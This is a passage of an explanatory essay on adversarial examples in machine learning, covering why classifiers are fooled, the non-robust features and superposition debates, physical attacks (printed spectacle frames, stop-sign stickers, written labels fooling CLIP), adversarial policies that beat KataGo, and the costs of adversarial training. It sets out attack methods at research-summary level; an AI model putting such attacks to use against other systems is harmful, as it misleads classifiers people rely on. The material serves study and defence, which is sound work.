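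A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives a classifier 150,528 inputs. Suppose each weight has a size of 0.01 and an attacker changes each input by 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. If every change is in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. A score that started at −3, a probability of 5%, would end at +2.9, or 95%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. Their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so they typically shift the score by about 0.015. A classifier can therefore cope well with noise and still fail against a deliberate change that is no larger.

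On this account, even the simplest classifiers should be vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed this with a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, which had an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99%. People can see that change but still read the digits easily. The change had to be larger than in the photograph example partly because each digit image has only 784 pixels.

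Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore tried changing each image in a single step, in the direction given by a linear approximation. This is now known as the fast gradient sign method. Under the same limit of a quarter of the brightness range, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

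The linear account also predicts that the direction of the change matters more than the exact starting point. As Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit further along the damaging direction, the network misclassified it across a wide, continuous range rather than in scattered pockets. If networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, the account also explains why a change that fools one can fool another. When their deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A network that responds only near particular points, and so behaves much less linearly, agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time. Averaging twelve networks hardly helped, as attacks on the whole group still produced errors on 91.1% of the digits. That would be surprising if each network had different weaknesses.

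Later measurements contradict the strict form of the account, which assumes that the network is linear around the image. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and apply a different linear formula in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its altered version usually lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. The network is therefore less linear in the direction of the attack. The small pushes can still add up, however, if the formulas along the path slope the same way.

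However, the arithmetic takes the weights as given and doesn't explain why training would produce thousands of small weights that respond to a pattern no person would notice.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the network responds to such patterns because they really do predict the label. They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

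$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho\ >\ 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from some permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma\ >\ 0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary data, but a tiny change to the input can reverse its prediction.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose photographs of cats contain a fixed pattern that makes some of the 150,528 inputs brighter by 0.001 and the rest darker by 0.001, while photographs of dogs contain the reverse pattern. Each input also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, a hundred times the size of the pattern, so nobody could see it. But a classifier that adds the inputs brightened in cat photographs and subtracts the rest gets a total of about +151 for cats and −151 for dogs,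 with a standard deviation of only 39, so it is right more than 99.99% of the time. An attacker who changes each input by 1/255 can shift the total by 590, which takes a typical cat from +151 to −440. Under the definitions, the feature's average agreement with the label falls from 0.97 to −2.83.

Real photographs don't come with a list of such patterns, so Ilyas and colleagues tested for them indirectly:

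1. They trained an ordinary network on a standard set of photographs.
2. They gave every training photograph a new target label. In one version they chose the target at random, and in the other they moved every class to a fixed different one, so that all cats might become deer.
3. They altered each photograph slightly until the network gave it the target label.
4. They relabelled each photograph with its target. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.
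5. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on clean photographs with the correct labels.

The new network learned something useful about clean photographs, which it would not have done if the alterations had merely exploited quirks of the original network. The table gives accuracy on clean test photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and from a reduced version of ImageNet.

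| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class moved to a fixed other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because everything a person could see in that training set pointed to the wrong answer. A network that had learned from the visible content would have labelled clean images of cats as deer and scored close to zero, whereas random guessing on CIFAR-10 scores 10%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones.

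This would explain transfer, because networks trained on similar data would pick up the same useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these photographs.

They also tried the reverse, building a training set that kept only the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on this set produced only a little resistance, which suggests that removing non-robust features from a dataset is harder than showing that they exist. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained this way classified 42.2% of photographs correctly when an attacker could change each input by 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the network trained to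 resist attacks.

### Leaks, copies and bugs

The journal Distill published several responses to the experiment, three of which tested whether its results supported its conclusion. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations contained faint traces of the target class's robust features. He trained a linear classifier on the relabelled photographs using only robust features. With random labels it reached 23.5% on clean photographs, so part of the original accuracy came from leaked robust features. With fixed labels it reached 6.8%, which is below chance. The random version is therefore weaker evidence for non-robust features than its higher accuracy suggests, and the main evidence comes from the fixed version.

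Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the alterations weren't necessary. He trained a network briefly, had it label its own training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs with their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the clean test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so the new network is partly a copy of the old one.

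In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that this restates their own hypothesis. If a half-trained network labels a horse "frog" because of a green background, a new network trained on that mistake can learn a useful feature, that green goes with frogs, which is often true. The reply is persuasive on that point, but Wallace's result does show that success with wrong labels doesn't by itself prove that the features are non-robust, because the new network may have learned from something easy to see, such as a green background.

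The most important objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He easily found alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They fooled their target 98.6% of the time, but made a newly trained network give the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these alterations, the new network scored 2.5% on clean photographs, compared with 23.7% for ordinary attacks. It had learned from the visible content instead of the alterations, which exploited faults in one network and carried no useful pattern.

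He also built a dataset with no vulnerable pattern in it. The images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when a network was trained until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 were enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, and became vulnerable by fitting the wrong labels, much as the classifiers in Puli and colleagues' experiments used noise to memorise exceptions.

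The high-dimensional geometry account explains how a classifier can hardly ever make a mistake and still have faults close to almost every input. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024), a LessWrong essay, describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a network had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million new points, but its boundary still cut through the spheres in places, so it would get some points wrong. In many dimensions, those points can be close to a typical input. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a cap covering only 0.1% of the surface lies about 0.14 from a typical point, while two typical points are about 1.4 apart. The geometry does not explain why different networks would make the same errors.

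Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's result. They said they had meant only that fixing bugs would not be enough, and had never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs. The remaining question is what proportion of them are bugs, which Crawford and colleagues tried to measure. They attacked one network and checked how much the altered photographs changed the outputs of four others that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted an attack as a probable bug if the others' outputs changed by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. With changes of 1/255 per input, 64.3% of the successful attacks were probable bugs, but with changes of 8/255 only 0.2% were. Faults in a single network seem to take smaller changes to exploit, and once an attacker can make larger changes, a standard attack mostly finds patterns that the networks share.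 The method assumes that all five networks learned the same patterns, so a useful pattern that only one of them had learned would count as a bug.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful the shared patterns are. They took datasets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them by three methods that don't use labels, such as reconstructing hidden parts of a picture. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79.1% of the original photographs' accuracy with all three methods, while non-robust features kept as little as 30.7%. Adversarial examples transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

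Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This is compatible with the relabelling experiment, which showed only that these features help to predict labels. Their conclusion suggests that the features contain little other information about the pictures. It also narrows the explanation of transfer, because the networks must learn in a similar way as well as share the same data.

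### More features than dimensions

One proposed explanation of what happens inside the network starts from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. At each layer, a network represents its input as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 20 numbers can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But it can store 100 features if their directions overlap, which works well as long as few features are active at once.

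The cost is interference. Let $v_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $a_i$ its strength. The layer holds the sum of all the $a_iv_i$, and when a later layer reads off feature $j$ it gets

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is the interference from every other feature that overlaps with $j$. If 100 directions share 20 dimensions, the typical overlap is at least about 0.2. With two or three other features active, the interference is usually small, and a network can learn to filter out small readings. But an attacker can change all 99 other features by 0.1 each, choosing the signs so that every contribution shifts the reading in the same direction. The reading then shifts by 99 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2. A change of the same total size (measured as a straight-line distance) made to feature $j$ alone would shift it by only about 1.

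*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tests the idea in a toy model based on earlier work by Elhage and colleagues. The model compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and is trained to reconstruct all 100. Researchers can measure superposition exactly in this model. They can also control it by changing how often each feature is active, because a model stores more features when they rarely occur together.

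Gorton and Lewis varied superposition across 30 models and attacked each one. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where the models arranged their features in opposite pairs. They then trained models to resist attacks, which reduced the number of features per dimension. The ordinary models had about twice as much interference as the resistant ones. So in the toy model, superposition and robustness each affect the other. Superposition does not fully explain robustness, however, since the resistant models were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict.

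In a real image network, ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody can simply turn superposition up or down in such a network. They compared versions trained against attacks of different strengths. They could not measure superposition directly, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's numbers from a small selection of learned features. The more robust the ResNet18, the smaller the autoencoder's error, which fits the idea that robust networks have less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other cause, but the error might also shrink because a network uses fewer features, even if those features overlap as much as before. Strong attacks also raised the number of active autoencoder features in the network's last stage to 2.8 times its usual level, as one would expect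 if such attacks work by activating many features at once. Weaker one-step attacks barely changed that number.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) made more precise predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input is a piece of evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass everything through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the classes overlap. From these overlaps, they calculated which change to the inputs should be most effective at flipping the network's answer. A standard attack found changes in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer had a dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

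Attacks may also transfer because networks arrange their features in similar ways. In the same task, when the inputs varied independently, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations between the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

Image classifiers matched the predictions less closely. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output, and used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than its source and target. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Overlap between classes therefore explains attacks on heavily compressed networks well, but explains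 attacks poorly when the layer has more dimensions, although interference in earlier layers could still matter. They call superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

### Would a network with more room be safe?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two accounts through an experiment on the same kind of toy model. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong and 70 were weak. Elimadi treated the weak ones as non-robust because a small change can overwhelm them. Training against attacks made the model drop exactly those 70 features at each of the four feature frequencies tested. At two of those frequencies, a model trained in the ordinary way dropped none. This suggests that training against attacks reduces superposition because it leads the model to discard non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store.

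The match is neat partly because of how Elimadi built the data. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so failing to reconstruct a weak feature adds only about 1/900 as much squared error as failing to reconstruct a strong one. Also, a non-robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense helps to predict the label, but Elimadi's model has no labels to predict. Elimadi acknowledges that his version is an approximation.

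The linear account is compatible with the other two, because each relies on many small contributions adding up. But Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task shows that linearity alone isn't enough to produce adversarial examples. Given enough dimensions, their main network had none even though it was entirely linear, because any change that altered its answer also altered the right answer. Small changes to the input cause an error only if the classifier combines the evidence differently from the rule that determines the correct label. Invisible patterns, memorised mistakes and overlapping features can all cause this difference.

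Ilyas and colleagues argue that a pattern is non-robust because of the data and the changes an attacker may make. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust if the network stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the verdict, and fragile if it overlaps with them. The two views predict different results for a network with enough room to store every feature separately. If superposition is the main cause, such a network should resist attacks without giving up any useful feature. If non-robust features are the main cause, it would still use something like the faint cat pattern, and a change of 1/255 would still reverse that pattern.

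The toy experiments can't settle this. Every input in Stevinson and colleagues' task is genuine evidence for a class, so there is no non-robust feature to exploit. Elimadi's model doesn't classify anything. Gorton and Lewis couldn't directly reduce superposition in a real network to see whether it became harder to fool.

Bugs seem to be a separate problem from the shared patterns. Crawford and colleagues tried a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights make little difference. At 1/255, the share of successful attacks that looked like bugs fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the size of change needed to manipulate the shared patterns stayed the same. Training against attacks made those patterns harder to manipulate but lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 94.1% to 87.8%. Both accounts predict this loss, one because the network gives up useful patterns and the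 other because it has less room for features, so the loss doesn't show which account is right.

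## Can classifiers be fooled outside the laboratory, and does training against attacks help?

The attacks described so far altered the numbers in an image file. An attacker outside the laboratory can usually change only what is in front of the camera. Spoofing means presenting a real object, person or text so that a classifier misclassifies it. This is harder than editing a file because cameras and printers introduce errors.

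### Spectacles, stickers and a handwritten note

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) measured this difficulty for face recognition in *Accessorize to a Crime*. By editing the image file directly, they made a network misidentify celebrities after changing each pixel of the face by an average of 1.7 brightness steps out of 255. Printing and scanning a pattern changed each pixel by an average of 22.9 steps, which would obscure such a small change. They therefore printed strong colours on spectacle frames that covered about 6% of the image.

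Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of two networks that had correctly identified every photograph of their bare faces. In five of the six tests of avoiding recognition, the networks misidentified the wearer in at least 97% of pictures. Impersonating a specific person was harder. A 41-year-old man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of pictures, but two of the six attempted impersonations worked only about 16% of the time, and never when the researchers required the network to reach a minimum confidence. The researchers also knew the networks' weights and took the pictures indoors, at a fixed distance. Still, most of each face remained visible, so in the successful trials the colours on the frames affected the networks' output more than the face did.

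In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier identified it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. A driver would have seen the stickers and ignored them, but the classifier responded to their pattern. Lu and colleagues soon replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), which found that standard object detectors still recognised such signs. A detector has to find the sign in a whole scene, while the classifier received a picture of the sign, so the sticker result does not show that a complete driving system would have made the same mistake.

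The third case needed no calculation. CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their accompanying text, classifies a picture by choosing which of several written labels fits it best. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) showed that text in the picture could decide which label CLIP chose. With the word "iPod" laid over a picture of a meerkat eight times, CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reported that CLIP also labelled an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and a poodle covered in dollar signs as a piggy bank.

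OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* traces these errors to parts of the network that respond both to a thing and to symbols of it. This response helps match pictures to captions, because a written word is often the best clue to the subject, but it becomes a spurious feature when the task is to name the object. More careful wording of the candidate labels later made these errors much rarer, so the network had probably detected the apple as well as the note. CLIP is several years old, and its errors are weak evidence of how often the vision-language models of 2026 make the same mistake.

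### Superhuman at Go, and beaten by a weak player

The board game Go is a good test of whether such failures disappear as systems become more skilled, because its best programs play far better than people. KataGo, the strongest program with public code, searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to estimate, among other things, who will win from a given position. It learned by playing against itself.

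Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet it lost to human amateurs. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

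More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in more than 90% of games. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be practically certain to win. So the attacker had found a general error in how KataGo judges ring-shaped groups, which a person could understand and use.

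In response, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's training games from positions of this kind. The original attacker then won none of its 50 games against one of the new networks. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a slight variation of the same strategy to win 47% of games against the repaired program, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough repairs would work. They first attacked newer versions of KataGo, which had received more than twice as much of this extra training. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR AI, one new attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 27% when it examined 65,536. The developer then added that attacker's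 positions to the training, but another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move.

Next, the researchers put their own copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the program quickly learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games. But the last attacker, trained with 26% of the computation used to train the defended program, won 42% of games against the final version when that version searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker, which had never played the earlier versions, needed less than 5% of that computation to win 81% of games when the final version searched 512 positions per move, but it won only 4% when the search increased to 4,096.

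Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached the level of top human players but still lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a hybrid of the two designs reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. However, that test used 24 games from the original attack, and the earlier repairs had also worked well until someone trained a new attacker. KataGo moved to transformer networks in August 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient, but this doesn't show that they judge rings correctly.

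These results are strong evidence against the idea that high average skill makes a program reliable in the worst case. Tseng and colleagues point out that worst-case reliability should be easy to achieve in Go, since an attacker can make only legal moves and the programs are more skilled than they need to be. The repairs did make the programs harder to attack, and defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so faster ways of finding attacks might eventually make the defence work. But the defended programs had been trained on many rings and still failed on variations that a person would see as almost the same.

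### Training on the worst version of every example

Adversarial training applies the same idea to classifiers. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are, and adversarial training minimises the average loss on the most damaging permitted version of each example:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

On CIFAR-10, the set of permitted changes $\Delta$ usually contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than 8/255 of the brightness range. Group-robust training also minimises a maximum, but takes it over groups of real examples instead of altered copies of one example. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it by altering the example in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and trims the total change whenever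 it exceeds the limit.

A linear classifier shows what this does. If no input may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the worst change reduces the margin by $\varepsilon$ times the total size of the weights:

$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\;=\;y\,w\cdot x\;-\;\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

Adversarial training therefore gives weight to an input only if it agrees with the label by more than $\varepsilon$ on average. In the earlier example, the invisible cat pattern shifted each input by 0.001, and the attacker could shift each by 1/255, or about 0.0039. Each unit of weight on that pattern now reduces the margin by 0.0029 instead of adding 0.001, so adversarial training removes the weight. The classifier loses a useful feature, and its ordinary accuracy falls unless other features can replace it.

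The same arithmetic shows why a classifier trained to resist faint changes to every pixel can remain vulnerable to a strong change in a few places, like the colours on the spectacle frames. Suppose another feature shifts a single input by 0.5. A change of 1/255 barely affects it, so adversarial training keeps it. But moving all 150,528 inputs by 1/255 adds up to a straight-line distance of about 1.5. An attacker allowed to apply all of that distance to one input could push it across the whole brightness range and reverse the feature.

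Tests on real networks also show that training against one kind of attack protects less well against others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks trained to resist small changes to every input, using attacks that limited the changes in other ways as well. The worst-case gap between kinds of change averaged 23.5 percentage points. Similarly, in a test on language models in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), training that focused on readable hostile prompts cut the success rate of one such attack from 45% to 7%, but that of another type of attack only from 62% to 25%.

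### What robustness costs

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that approximating the inner maximum in ten steps makes each training step take nine times as much computation. The loss of ordinary accuracy was hard to see until *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinarily trained ones. The table gives averages for three of its four test settings. The last column compares each network with an ordinarily trained one of the same design or, where no figure existed, a closely related design.

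| Test and largest change per input | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The averages include some old and weak networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the comparison classified 75.28% of pictures correctly under a standard set of four attacks, and 93.6% of unaltered pictures, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary networks. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that robust accuracy on this test had risen from 44% to 71% in about six years, so progress has since slowed a good deal.

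People don't score 100% either. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network scored 74% on pictures altered to fool it. They showed such pictures to volunteers and estimated human accuracy at about 90%. In the remaining tenth, the alteration had changed what the picture looked like, so the original label no longer fitted. The realistic gap is therefore about 15 points rather than 25. The comparison still favours people, because the attack targeted the network and nobody can calculate the most damaging change for a human viewer in the same way.

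Bartoldson and colleagues also used networks of many sizes to estimate how robustness grows with computation. Their formula predicts that robustness levels off near 90%, about the human level, but that reaching the human level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Davis recounts a related disagreement from 2018. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that adversarial training would probably work given a large enough network and enough data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, expected that no feasible amount of computing power would remove the faults. The formula supports Christiano's guess in principle, but only for one narrow kind of change to small pictures, and the computation required is infeasible with present methods.

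### When nobody is attacking

One objection to adversarial training is that most errors in practice involve no attacker. The pneumonia networks failed in a new hospital without anyone altering a scan, and a clinic choosing between two classifiers might reasonably prefer the one that makes fewer mistakes on ordinary patients. If adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by eight points and no attack ever comes, it does harm. It also requires someone to specify in advance which changes don't affect the correct label. Wei Dai, commenting on Davis's essay, found it unclear how to do this for judgements about how good a situation is. He also suspected that adversarial training makes a system rely less on certain features without fixing the underlying problem.

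Davis replies that worst-case tests matter even to someone who expects no attack, because they show what a system has learned. For example, enthusiasts and professionals had used the Go program KataGo for years without reporting that it misjudges ring-shaped groups of stones, and ordinary games between strong players would have given little hint of it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses attacks purely for diagnosis. The attacker makes only legal moves in a board game, chosen to lead a model into an illegal reply. This tests whether the model has learned the rules or only what usual games look like. An optimiser may also produce an attack that no one intended, as when training pushes a model towards whatever a learned judge scores highly.

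Nakkiran's experiments showed that some successful attacks exploit a fault peculiar to one network, which may never matter on natural inputs. Davis cites an experiment that gives better evidence of what adversarial training changes. Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs to fool adversarially trained networks, and the same alterations changed what people saw, whereas random changes of the same size did not. Adversarial training had apparently led the networks to rely on features closer to the ones people use.

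Sharif and colleagues found that in one of their networks, which recognised ten people, frames covering 6% of the image never prevented one of the three wearers from being recognised. He needed frames covering 10% to avoid recognition in 80% of pictures. He was the only person who had worn glasses in that network's training photographs, and the researchers suspected that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. If so, it might mistake someone else wearing glasses for him, even if that person had no intention of deceiving anyone.

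## Do classifiers need training examples close to the case in hand?

The failures described so far involved a misleading feature or an attacker. A classifier may also fail because its training data contained nothing like the new case. The strongest version of this claim is that a classifier needs a close counterpart, a training example that resembles the new case in both content and style. To recognise a pencil sketch of a dog, it would need another pencil sketch of a dog in its training data.

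Researchers can look through a training set of a few thousand photographs to check whether it contains examples like the test case. CLIP and similar models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures, too many for anyone to inspect one by one. These models may succeed on sketches because they generalise well, or only because their training data includes many sketches.

### Measuring closeness

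To find out, researchers need a way to measure how close a test picture is to the training data. The usual method starts from embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that a network produces for pictures. Similar pictures get embeddings that point in similar directions, so their cosine similarity is close to 1. The nearest-neighbour similarity of a test picture $t$ to a training set $D$ is its highest cosine similarity to any training picture:

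$$s(t,D)=\max_{x\in D}\ \cos\big(e(t),\,e(x)\big)$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of picture $x$. If a sketch has similarities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 to three training pictures, its nearest-neighbour similarity is 0.9. Adding pictures to the training set can raise this number but never lower it, so huge collections tend to contain closer matches.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, applied this measure to versions of CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. They tested the models on sketches of the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet. When the closest training picture had a similarity of about 0.38 to the sketch, CLIP classified 35% of the sketches correctly. When the training set contained a duplicate of the sketch, accuracy reached 69%.

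Accuracy clearly rises with closeness, but this doesn't show that the duplicates caused the higher accuracy. Sketches that people copy around the web may also be clearer, or show more common objects. Even 35% accuracy is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

A single training picture sometimes determines whether a network classifies a test picture correctly. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 2,000 networks on random subsets of ImageNet, each containing 70% of the training pictures. For any training picture, they could compare the networks trained on it with those that weren't. If the first group classified a test picture correctly 80% of the time and the second group 60%, the training picture had an influence of 0.2 on that test picture.

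They looked for test pictures on which a memorised training picture had an influence of at least 0.15. A memorised picture was one whose label the networks tended to get wrong unless they had trained on it. They found 1,462 such test pictures, or 2.92% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended on just one training picture. The training and test pictures usually looked alike. Close counterparts therefore matter for some unusual cases, but most test pictures didn't depend this strongly on any single memorised example. Those pictures may still have depended on a group of similar examples, which this method would miss.

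### Removing the closest pictures

To test for causation, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the pictures closest to the test sketches from CLIP's training data and trained it again. They set the cutoff using ImageNet, whose training pictures are nearly all photographs. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in the ImageNet training set, then removed every web picture that was more similar to the sketch than that one. If the best ImageNet match had a similarity of 0.6, for example, they removed every web picture above 0.6.

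This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs hardly changed. Networks trained on ImageNet alone that do equally well on photographs would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. By this measure, CLIP's remaining training data was no closer to the sketches than ImageNet was, yet CLIP scored about 30 points higher.

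The result is strong evidence that classifiers don't need near-copies of the test pictures in their training set. But the rule removed a web picture only if it was very similar to a particular test sketch, so less similar sketches of dogs stayed in the training set, along with sketches of other things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues noted this, and left open whether CLIP could recognise sketches of dogs after training only on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

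### The drawings that remained

A year later, the same group's *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguished two ways in which training data can make a test too easy. Sample contamination means the training data contains copies or near-copies of the test items. Domain contamination means it contains items of the same general kind, such as other drawings, even if they show different things. The earlier experiment had dealt only with sample contamination.

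To measure domain contamination, the researchers labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand as natural photographs, renditions or ambiguous. Renditions are drawings, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures. The researchers used most of these labels to train classifiers to sort the whole collection, and accepted a picture as a photograph or a rendition only at a confidence level where the classifiers were right 98% of the time. By this strict standard, the pruned training sets of 2023 still contained at least 11 million renditions.

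They then trained CLIP on 57 million pictures that the classifier had accepted as photographs, and compared it with versions trained on equally large sets that mixed photographs with other pictures. They also removed photographs from some tests that were meant to contain only drawings.

| 57 million training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
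| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The version trained only on photographs classified photographs at least as well as the others did, so its weakness on renditions wasn't a general weakness. As its training set grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures, its accuracy on most rendition tests stayed at around 40% of that of a version trained on an equally large random sample. The researchers didn't balance which objects appeared in each collection, so some of the gap could come from objects that people draw more often than they photograph.

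The two experiments are compatible. CLIP did not need near-copies of the test sketches in its training data, but it lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without examples of that kind.

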